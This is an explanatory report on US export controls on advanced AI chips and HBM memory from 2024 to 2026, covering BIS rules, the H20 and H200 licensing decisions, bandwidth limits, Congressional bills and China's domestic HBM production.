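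Since 2022, the test for memory chips had been a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features on a chip) of 18 nanometers or less. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that factories could fit more memory into an area by rearranging the cells or stacking the dies, without reducing the half-pitch. The December rule replaced the half-pitch test with two measures, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised them in January. A chip has to meet only one of the criteria.

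| Measure | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a memory cell | Under 0.0019 square micrometers | Under 0.0026 square micrometers |
| Memory density | Over 0.288 gigabits per mm² | Over 0.20 gigabits per mm² |
| Through-silicon vias per die | No limit | Over 3,000 |

The December rule also restricted certain machines that etch the holes for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that pass through a die and link it to the dies above and below. HBM needs thousands of these connections to get its bandwidth.

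BIS had taken its December figures from an industry roadmap. They match the textbook layout of a DRAM cell, which occupies six squares with sides equal to the half-pitch:

6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometers, or about 0.0019 square micrometers

The cells that the industry sells as 18-nanometer technology turned out to be larger, so factories that BIS had meant to cover fell outside the definition. By the same formula, the January limit of 0.0026 corresponds to a half-pitch of almost 21 nanometers.

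Stacking raises the measured density because exporters divide the capacity of the whole stack by its footprint. Eight dies with 0.15 gigabits per square millimeter each would individually be below the January limit, but stacked they reach 1.2, six times that limit. The December rule also contained a mistake in its units. BIS set the limit in gigabits but told companies in a note to measure capacity in gigabytes, which are eight times as large. A 16-gigabyte stack on 110 square millimeters has a density of 1.16 in gigabits but only 0.145 in gigabytes, so a company that followed the note could have concluded that the stack was below the December limit of 0.288. BIS corrected the unit in January.

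### The foundry presumption

The January rule mainly concerned processors. Foundries, which make chips that other companies design, could no longer simply accept any customer's description of a chip's performance. From January 31, 2025, foundries and packaging companies had to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors, met 3A090.a and was for data centers. The license requirement applied to shipments worldwide because a customer outside China might pass the chips on.

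A foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- An approved or authorized designer states that the chip's processing performance and performance density are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

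Under the second and third routes, the transistor limit for chips without HBM rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. Through 2026, leaving out HBM makes no difference to the limit. BIS did not explain the increases. Ordinary processors tend to gain transistors with each generation, so a fixed limit would gradually catch more of them, and a chip without HBM is less likely to be for large AI systems.

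BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 packaging companies. Other designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could count as authorized if they gave the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry had to report to BIS every quarter. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can't obtain either status. A Chinese designer of a large phone or car processor must therefore use one of the transistor routes, and its foundry needs a license if the transistor count is too high, even if the chip performs poorly on AI work.

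The H20 could not have passed on transistor count, because it has HBM and uses the H100's die, which has 80 billion transistors. But Nvidia is an approved designer, so its statement that the chip was below the processing and density limits was enough for it to pass.

Authorized designer status was originally due to become much harder to keep after April 13, 2026. From then on, a company would have had to apply for approval and would have lost its authorized status 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the agency, told S&P Global that the extension let designers from allied countries continue without worrying about the 180-day limit.

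### Counting transistors

BIS wanted measures that a foundry could check for itself. A foundry knows which process it uses, and it can estimate a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, then adding the results. If a process fits 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a 250-square-millimeter die counts as 25 billion and passes, but two of them in one package count as 50 billion and fail. This method usually overestimates the total because few designs fill the die. A foundry with a borderline chip may therefore use design software to get a closer estimate.

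Processing performance is much harder to verify. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), contracts can prohibit a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and the file may not reveal the chip's performance anyway. The customer may also have another company package the dies, which might combine several into a product above the limits. TSMC had faced a similar problem in 2022, when it had to decide whether to believe Biren's figures. BIS now said that companies kept using intermediaries and shell companies to get around the controls.

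The earlier warning sign, more than 50 billion transistors together with HBM, was too narrow. BIS had determined that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the criteria in 3A090, and a customer could order a die just below that number and have it combined with others later.

The new limit of 30 billion transistors has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The H100 has a TPP of 15,840 and 80 billion transistors, so a chip of the same design with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the threshold of 4,800. This suggests that an efficient chip under the limit could be an advanced AI chip, although BIS considered that "very unlikely". Such a chip would still legally need a license, because being under the limit removes only the presumption, but the foundry would have less reason to suspect it.

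The text of the rule also has errors. It sets higher limits for chips without HBM in 2027 and 2029 but not in 2028. Under one paragraph, foundries are to presume that chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors are restricted, which contradicts the rest of the note and the explanation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In February 2025, BIS corrected a table that had applied the worldwide license requirement to everything in the entry except 3A090.a, the chips it was meant to cover, but reprinted the paragraph about 30 billion transistors unchanged.

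### China's HBM supply in late 2026

Chinese companies had time to prepare for the memory rule. In August 2024, the press reported that Huawei and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected new restrictions, and the rule gave suppliers until December 31 to comply. A stockpile delays the effect of an import restriction, so Chinese chip production in the first year after the rule is weak evidence of how well it worked.

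The leading Chinese DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), has since begun making HBM3E. *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, dates the start of risk production (an early run before the process is fully proven) to August 2026. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* also describes production in small quantities.

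In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people who said that CXMT would go ahead with production although as few as 20 percent of its chips were usable. Popa (2026) reports in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that 20 to 30 percent are usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and that production will start within two months. Tom's Hardware reports in *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* that mass production is possible in 2027.

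At a yield of 20 percent, CXMT has to make five stacks to get one that works, while SK Hynix has to make about 1.4. HardverFokusz.hu puts CXMT's yield at 30 percent for making the dies and 70 percent for stacking and packaging them, or 21 percent overall. If these figures are right, making the dies is a bigger problem than stacking them. The site also reports that CXMT's product performs more like HBM3 than HBM3E.

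A company would not normally start volume production with such losses. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the decision to a memory shortage in China and to restrictions on importing critical equipment. The limit on loose HBM and the controls on DRAM factories probably both contributed, but the available figures don't separate their effects from those of high demand or the ordinary difficulty of learning to make HBM.

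Huawei's Ascend 950 series uses HBM that the company developed itself, according to CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026), a Chinese financial news item that draws on brokers' research. The 950DT has 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, the same as the H20. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports plans for a successor in early 2027, the 960DT, with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth.

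Eight of the largest HBM3E stacks, at 36 gigabytes and 1.2 terabytes a second each, would match the 960DT's 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth. CXMT's version has eight layers, which would normally give 24 gigabytes, so a 960DT would need twelve stacks. At its reported yields, CXMT would have to make 40 to 60 stacks to equip one chip.

Huawei may avoid this problem with its own design. Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, describes a paper that the company will present in February 2027 on memory with 4,096 data pins, twice as many as the current HBM4 standard. The design joins five layers of silicon by bonding whole wafers together. The brokers cited by CFi.CN argue that this achieves high bandwidth without the most advanced lithography machines, which China has trouble importing. A conference paper can show that the design works,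 but not how many stacks Huawei can make or at what cost.

It is also unclear who makes the memory that Huawei already sells. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei had not named a source for it, and that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume. Earlier that month, Stan (2026) reported in *HBM smuggling*, citing The Information, that Huawei had told some customers to find their own HBM for its AI chips. Huawei would have had little reason to do that if it had plenty of memory, so its own supply was probably still well short of demand.

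Some of the missing memory reaches China illegally. Stan describes smuggling through Hong Kong and the use of decoy processors. Smugglers appear to use the decoys to exploit the exclusion for packaged memory, because a stack that needs a license on its own can look like part of an unrestricted chip.

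## How did bandwidth limits on whole chips return in April 2025?

On April 9, 2025, four months after BIS restricted separate memory stacks, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The notice was private, and BIS did not change the text of 3A090. The new requirement was based on the finished chip's bandwidth, which BIS had not used to decide which exports to China needed a license since it dropped the interconnect limit in 2023.

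### What Nvidia and AMD disclosed

Nvidia made the notice public six days later in a securities filing. The passage that heise online quotes covers the H20 and any other chip that reaches its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth "or a combination thereof". The government told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China. On April 14, it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

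The stated reason does not quite fit the government's decision to limit bandwidth. BIS defines a supercomputer by its arithmetic speed and volume, not its bandwidth. Nvidia's L20 performs about 60 trillion 32-bit operations a second and the H20 44 trillion, so a buyer would need fewer L20s to reach the supercomputer limit. Yet the new requirement apparently did not cover the L20, which has much less bandwidth. Fast memory and links help thousands of chips work as one machine, so bandwidth may still be a reasonable warning sign. The supercomputer controls also gave BIS a legal basis for acting by letter, even if it was mainly worried about inference.

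On the day of Nvidia's disclosure, the Institute for Progress argued that Chinese companies had probably built such supercomputers already. Fidelity quotes its claim that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, very probably in violation of the supercomputer controls. The institute also considered DeepSeek's V3 cluster a likely breach, but that depends on which number format is used to measure it. The cluster's 2,048 H800s each perform 67 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, for a total of 137 quadrillion, which is below the limit of 200 quadrillion. They easily exceed the limit in TF32, the reduced-precision format that the institute used for the H20.

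Nvidia first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20s that it could no longer sell. Nvidia (2025) ultimately recorded $4.5 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter, or about 380,000 chips at the average price of $12,000 given by the Institute for Progress.

AMD (2025) disclosed a similar requirement for the MI308, its data-center chip for China, and warned of charges of up to about $800 million. The requirement also applied to other countries under US arms embargoes and to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places. In its second-quarter results, AMD (2025) reported a charge of about $800 million, which turned an operating profit of roughly $670 million into a loss of $134 million.

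Investors also expected the suppliers to lose business. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in SK Hynix, which makes HBM, fell 3.9 percent, compared with almost 7 percent for Nvidia and 7.6 percent for AMD.

### The limits Intel gave its customers

Nvidia's description used the H20 as the benchmark and gave no numbers. Read literally, it would have let Nvidia sell a chip with 3.9 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and slightly slower links than the H20's.

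The numbers became public through Intel, which sold its Gaudi AI chips in China. investingLive relays a Financial Times report that Intel had told Chinese customers a chip would need a license if it reached any of these limits:

- a total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second;
- an input-output bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes a second;
- a total of 1,700 gigabytes a second for the two together.

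This is an indirect account of a private notice, and Nvidia's notice may have been worded differently. But Nvidia's next chip for China had memory bandwidth just below 1,400, and members of Congress later put the same three figures into bills. Both facts suggest that Intel's figures were right and applied to other companies too.

The H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second is almost three times the limit. Its input-output bandwidth is harder to judge, because Intel's message, as reported, did not define the term. If BIS counted it as in 2022, adding both directions and including the connection to the server, the H20 has:

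900 + 128 = 1,028

The H20's input-output bandwidth is below the limit of 1,100 gigabytes a second. The Financial Times described the H20 as far above the limits, which is true of its memory bandwidth and its total bandwidth (5,028 gigabytes a second), but apparently not of its input-output bandwidth alone. The H100 has the same links, so it would also be under the input-output limit. A chip from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 machine would exceed it, because its NVLink alone carries 1,800 gigabytes a second.

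In practice, the memory limit rules out the usual arrangement of five or six HBM stacks around a processor. At typical speeds, one HBM3E stack delivers 1,178 gigabytes a second, which is under the limit, but two stacks exceed it. Two HBM3 stacks also exceed it, at 1,638 gigabytes a second. A designer could use three of the older HBM2E stacks, which together deliver 1,383 gigabytes a second.

The 2022 interconnect limit was lower, at 600 gigabytes a second, but it applied only to chips that also reached the processing limit. The new limits, as Intel reported them, applied regardless of a chip's processing performance. Nvidia had stayed under the 2023 limits by disabling most of the H100's arithmetic capacity, but cutting the H20's capacity further would not have exempted it in April 2025.

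### What the combined limit adds

With only the two separate limits, a company could design a chip just below both. The combined limit prevents this, as these invented designs show. All figures are in gigabytes per second.

| Memory | Input-output | Total | License? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,399 | 1,099 | 2,498 | Yes, because of the total |
| 850 | 850 | 1,700 | Yes, because of the total |
| 1,399 | 300 | 1,699 | No |
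| 600 | 1,099 | 1,699 | No |

To bring the H20 under the separate limits, Nvidia would only have had to cut its memory bandwidth to 1,399 GB/s, because its links were already below their limit. With the links unchanged, the combined limit would have required memory bandwidth below 672 GB/s, about a sixth of the original. Nvidia could instead have set memory bandwidth at 1,399 GB/s and cut the links to 300 GB/s. The server connection uses 128 GB/s of that, which would have left 172 GB/s for NVLink, or 19 percent of the original 900 GB/s.

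The combined limit counts memory bandwidth and link bandwidth equally, although they serve different purposes. A designer can therefore divide the allowance between them in whatever way is most useful. For running models that fit on one chip, nearly all of it goes to memory. The resulting chip is poorly suited to large training clusters, which is consistent with the government's stated concern about supercomputers.

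### A chip at 1,398 gigabytes a second

Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D is based on Blackwell, the chip design that followed the H100's, and uses graphics memory instead of HBM. In August 2025, Reuters reported that its memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes a second, just below the limit of 1,400.

The next table compares the RTX Pro 6000D with the H20 and the L20, in gigabytes a second. The figures are based on the assumptions that the RTX Pro 6000D communicates only through a server connection as fast as the H100's, and that the L20's connection is the same as the L40S's.

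| | Limit | H20 | RTX Pro 6000D | L20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1,400 | 4,000 | 1,398 | 864 |
| Input-output | 1,100 | 1,028 | 128 | 64 |
| Total | 1,700 | 5,028 | 1,526 | 928 |
| License under the April limits? | | Yes | No | No |

The RTX Pro 6000D is 174 GB/s below the combined limit, so only the memory bandwidth limit constrained its design. It has 35 percent of the H20's memory bandwidth. For the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, its maximum single-user decode speed is 20 tokens a second, compared with 57 on the H20.

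The L20 met the new limits without any changes. Nvidia had designed it in 2023 to stay under the density limit, and its graphics memory kept bandwidth well below 1,400 GB/s.

### A private letter or a published rule?

The April notices were apparently "is informed" letters, which BIS can send when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a prohibited use. BIS used the same method in August 2022, relying on the provision for military users. The supercomputer reason in Nvidia's filing suggests that BIS used a different provision in April 2025.

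A letter can take effect on the day the company receives it. BIS released its 2023 rule a month before the new limits applied, and its memory rule of December 2024 gave suppliers until the end of that month. Nvidia sold its $4.6 billion of H20s in the little over ten weeks between the start of its quarter on January 27 and the letter. At that rate, a month's notice would have let it ship another $1.9 billion worth, or about 160,000 chips. Customers would probably have tried to buy more if they had known the limits were coming.

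Nvidia knew about the requirement for six days before the public did. Data Center Dynamics notes that reports from that week had claimed the administration had decided against new restrictions after Jensen Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. A Chinese company planning a data center around H20s would have had no official text to check.

A published rule applies to every exporter, while a letter binds only its recipients. BIS could cover Nvidia, AMD and Intel with a few letters because so few companies made these chips. But the restrictions would not have applied to a start-up with a similar product until BIS noticed it and sent it a letter.

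A letter is as binding as a rule for the company that receives it, with the same penalties for ignoring it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind these controls, exempts both letters and rules from the usual public comment requirements and from most court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS usually publishes its reasons for a rule anyway, and often invites comments and answers them. Outsiders can't point out mistakes in the text of a letter, as several did after the 2022 and 2023 rules.

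Defenders of letters say they are fast and let BIS act on a specific risk without restricting a whole industry. Critics say companies that receive no letter have to guess what the law requires, as did the server makers who asked BIS in 2022 whether Nvidia's restrictions applied to them. Secrecy also does little to stop redesigns, because the recipient has to know the limit to obey it, and Nvidia got within 2 gigabytes a second of a limit that BIS had not published.

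A letter therefore suits an emergency better than a lasting policy. BIS followed its August 2022 letters with a public rule within six weeks, but it did not do the same with the April 2025 limits.

### Licenses promised, priced and barely used

In mid-July 2025, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had assured the company it would grant licenses. AMD said the government would also move ahead with its MI308 applications. Hsiao reports in *AMD says US export license review delays MI308 GPU shipments to China* that AMD's applications were still under review in August, when the company left the chip out of its revenue forecast.

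BIS began issuing H20 licenses in August. President Trump confirmed that in return Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China. At $12,000 a chip, that comes to $1,800 for each H20.

The arrangement raised legal doubts because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. It also fitted poorly with the reason for the restriction, since a payment does not make a chip less useful in a supercomputer. In late August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

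By then, Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Bloomberg reported in August that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which did not need a US license.

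Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the few weeks before the April letter. Nvidia had some licenses by then, so the license requirement alone can't explain the low figure. Chinese policy probably explains much of it, and Chinese buyers also had more domestic chips to choose from.

The technical limits did not change between April and August, and the H20 exceeded them throughout. Nvidia could not count on getting a license in April, but BIS was issuing licenses in August.

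### The April limits in Congress

The decision to allow H20 sales led some members of Congress to seek limits the administration couldn't waive so easily. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the GAIN AI Act, a bill from Republican senator Jim Banks, as an attempt to deal with that decision.

The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) copies all three of Intel's figures. It would require a license for a data-center chip that reaches either the TPP and density limits of 2023 or any of the three bandwidth limits. Only the bandwidth limits cover the H20. A House version, published in October by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), contains the same memory limit.

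The bill would still have allowed sales, but an exporter would have had to advertise the chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days and give preference to any who wanted them. The exporter would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, could not foresee one over the next 12 months, and was not offering foreign customers better terms. BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certification.

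The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) said the requirements were impossible to meet and warned that they would hurt worldwide demand for American chips. The forecast seems the hardest requirement to meet, because a company that makes several products on the same production lines would have to predict that exporting one chip would not delay a comparable one for an American customer up to a year later.

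The White House opposed the bill too. Its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure from the annual defense bill, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the Senate passed the defense bill with the measure in October. Negotiators removed the measure from the final version.

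Banks tried again in April 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which repeats the GAIN AI Act's limits for "covered" chips. BIS would have to send Congress each proposed license for a covered chip, along with several certifications about national security and American supply, at least 30 days before approving it. The bill would also cancel existing licenses and suspend new ones until the administration submitted a national AI strategy.

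A stricter category, "restricted" chips, has no bandwidth limit. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the lower TPP and density limits of 2023 apply instead. In June, Representative Brian Mast offered nearly the same text for the House defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would make BIS refuse every license for a restricted chip.

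If Nvidia released a chip with the H20's arithmetic and density but twice its memory bandwidth, the bill would treat it as covered, so BIS could still license it, however fast the memory was. The strictest part of the bill has no limit on memory bandwidth, the same omission that let the H20 through in 2023, although such a chip would now need a license.

The 2026 bill also excludes central processing units, the general-purpose processors in servers, which the 2025 text did not. The bandwidth limits may explain the change. A server processor with twelve channels of ordinary DDR5 memory, at 51.2 gigabytes a second each, and eight connections like the one between an H100 and its server has a total of:

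12 × 51.2 + 8 × 128 = 1,638

Slightly faster memory would bring it to 1,700, although it is not an AI chip. The bills take their definitions of TPP and density from 3A090 but do not define memory or interconnect bandwidth, so it is unclear whether the connections to other components count. Biren and TSMC had faced the same question in 2022.

Putting the limits into law would make them harder to change. Under the GAIN AI Act, BIS would have had to wait three years before adding new parameters, and then publish them for comment. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let BIS modify its limits two years after the strategy was submitted, but only after consulting Congress and winning a majority vote of the government's interagency export committee, neither of which is required for a letter.

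In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks' office announced that the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 included the AI OVERWATCH Act (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* lists two companion bills, one on tracking exported chips and one on chipmaking equipment. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

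*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the measures. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and expected to release the full text within days. Congress had not voted on the bill by December 4.

Negotiators have changed the act since April. Banks's office and Faisal both describe an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips, while Mast's text set no end date. Neither account mentions the bandwidth limits, which could also have changed. If they remain, figures that first became public through Intel's message to its customers will become federal law.

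## How did the January 2026 rule use processing and memory limits to permit sales?

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, far exceeds both the 2023 processing limits and the unpublished memory limit of April 2025. In return, he wrote, "$25% will be paid to the United States of America", according to the news site ArcaMax. BIS put the policy into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026.

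### Two ceilings for case-by-case review

The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, which the rule calls "total DRAM bandwidth", under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chips that reach either limit still face a presumption of denial.

The rule did not change 3A090, so the H200 still needs a license for China. The new ceilings only determine which license applications BIS considers on their merits, and BIS can still refuse them. The TPP ceiling of 21,000 is 4.4 times the level at which 3A090.a.1 applies, and the memory ceiling of 6,500 is 4.6 times the limit that Intel gave its customers in 2025.

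Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and direct shipments from there to China still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia must first bring the chips to the United States. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive. The constitutional ban on export taxes, which was one objection to the H20 payment, does not cover import tariffs, so this route probably has a legal purpose too.

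The presumption of denial also remains for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries. Tencent could get case-by-case review for chips going to a data center in Shanghai, but not for the same chips going to one in Malaysia.

### Applying the ceilings to four chips

AMD's MI325X performs 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The fourth chip, the B30A, was Nvidia's proposed successor to the H20. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the B30A would have one die, where the B300 has two, and about half the B300's computing power, so the table halves the B300's figures.

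| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| B30A | About 27,000 | About 4,000 | Presumption of denial |

The B30A has less memory bandwidth than the H200 and fails only on processing. Even that depends on the bit length:

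- 8 bits: 2,250 × 8 = 18,000
- 4 bits: 6,750 × 4 = 27,000

Halving the bit length usually doubles the processing rate, so the score stays the same. The B300's design instead triples the rate between 8 and 4 bits, which raises the score. The B30A exceeds the ceiling only because of its 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia could bring it under the ceiling by slowing that arithmetic, but the rule's separate cap on exports would then be an obstacle.

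BIS describes the eligible chips as the H200 "and its equivalents", but the ceilings fit AMD's MI325X much more closely. The MI325X is 0.4 percent below the processing ceiling and 8 percent below the memory ceiling, while the H200 is about 25 percent below both. Ceilings of 16,000 for processing and 5,000 gigabytes a second for memory would have admitted the H200 and excluded the MI325X. BIS most likely started from the MI325X and rounded up. It had some room to do so because the next step up in memory was large. The B300 has 8,000 gigabytes a second, and even eight ordinary HBM3 stacks, at 819 each, would total 6,552, slightly over the ceiling.

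### Counting memory traffic

The January rule defines both kinds of bandwidth, unlike the April 2025 limits as Intel relayed them. Total DRAM bandwidth covers all traffic between the chip and its DRAM, whether that is HBM in the same package or graphics memory on the circuit board. The rule counts interconnect bandwidth much as in 2022, but its notes explicitly exclude traffic to other chips in the same package.

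Some memory traffic could count as DRAM bandwidth, as interconnect bandwidth, or as neither. Suppose a processor reads 6,000 gigabytes a second from its own HBM and another 600 from memory attached to a companion chip. If the companion chip is in a separate package, the exporter can count the 600 as interconnect bandwidth, so total DRAM bandwidth stays at 6,000, which is under the ceiling. If the companion chip is in the same package, the 600 does not count as interconnect bandwidth. It would then go uncounted, but a BIS note requires exporters to include in total DRAM bandwidth any memory traffic they leave out of interconnect bandwidth. The total is therefore 6,600, which is over the ceiling.

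The notes thus ensure that memory traffic counts under one of the two definitions, but a designer can still gain by shifting it from memory bandwidth to interconnect bandwidth. The January rule does not cap interconnect bandwidth, whereas the April 2025 combined limit of 1,700 would have counted the traffic under either definition. This approach has practical limits, since memory in another package takes longer to reach and BIS would see the interconnect figure in the application.

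The definition also covers only DRAM. Some AI chips keep a model's weights in SRAM, a faster type of memory on the processor die. The American company Groq advertises a memory bandwidth of 80 terabytes a second for one such chip, more than twelve times the limit, but none of that bandwidth counts toward it. However, each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a large model needs hundreds of them.

### Declarations and laboratory tests

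An applicant must declare five specifications: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, in-package DRAM capacity, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. The rule limits only the first two. The applicant must also explain any changes to the specifications since the chip's launch, which makes it harder to sell an improved version under an old name.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the declared specifications, except power consumption. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample it picks from the batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that used it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

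Testing a chip is better than relying on the manufacturer's specifications, but a benchmark can't establish its theoretical peak memory bandwidth. Liu's measurements on H20s reached 81 percent of the advertised bandwidth. At that rate, a chip with a true peak of 7,000 gigabytes a second would measure about 5,700 and appear eligible. A laboratory would also have to check the memory's clock speed and the width of its connection.

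The applicant must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American customers. This is a demanding commitment because TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with versions of the same manufacturing process. The chips must not go to military users, and the buyer must screen its customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely. BIS also requires a list of remote users located or headquartered in China and seven other places.

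One condition may apply more broadly than BIS intended. If a buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any end user not listed on the license, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba is a cloud provider and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would require Alibaba to get BIS's agreement before publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s.

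### TPP as a unit of quantity

The rule also uses TPP to limit how much computing power a company can export in total. BIS had tried something similar in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, when it released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework would have limited chip sales to most of the world. Eighteen close allies faced no national limit, and the presumption of denial remained for countries under arms embargoes. Each remaining country got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, with separate allowances for small orders and approved data center companies.

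To see how much of its allocation an order uses, a country multiplies the number of chips by the TPP of each. This is more flexible than counting chips, because a country can choose between many weak ones and fewer strong ones. But it takes no account of memory:

| Chip | Chips in 790 million TPP | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,900 | 167,000 |
| H200 | 49,900 | 239,000 |
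| MI325X | 37,800 | 227,000 |

A country that chose H200s over H100s would have had 43 percent more memory bandwidth for the same allocation.

The framework never came into use. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, arguing that it burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

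The January 2026 rule instead caps exports based on US sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives two versions of this cap. The preamble limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The legal text compares the chips' aggregate total processing performance (TPP), counted from the product's first commercial shipments in the United States until the license application. The press mostly repeated the first version. For example, the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* describes the cap as half the number of chips sold in the United States.

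For a single model, counting chips and counting TPP give the same limit, because every chip has the same TPP. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s to American customers, it can export 500,000 under either method. The limits differ if an exporter can pool several models. If it has sold a million chips with a TPP of 20,000 and a million with a TPP of 10,000 in the United States, it could export a million of the stronger model under a limit based on the number of chips. Under a limit based on TPP, it could export 15 billion TPP, or 750,000 of those chips. The legal text refers to "the same advanced computing commodities", which suggests that BIS wanted a separate calculation for each model, but then it had no need to use TPP.

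Because of the cap, chipmakers have to sell China the same models they sell in the United States instead of designing special ones for it. The cap is half of a model's US sales, so a model that no American customer has bought can't meet the condition, however weak it is. This would exclude a slowed-down B30A, and apparently the H20 too, although the H20 is far below both ceilings. According to the rule's summary, eligible chips must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, but the legal text doesn't include that date.

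### Arguments for and against the ceilings

The administration's main argument, as Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) summarizes it, was that the chips are generations behind the latest technology. The H200 has 29 percent of the TPP of the B300, which was already on sale, but 60 percent of its memory bandwidth, so it lags much less for decode than for training. BIS also presented the conditions as a way to ensure that American buyers come first.

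Opponents compared the H200 with what Chinese companies could otherwise get. At a hearing the day after BIS filed the rule, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), the expert witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but all warned that more American chips would help China's AI industry and military.

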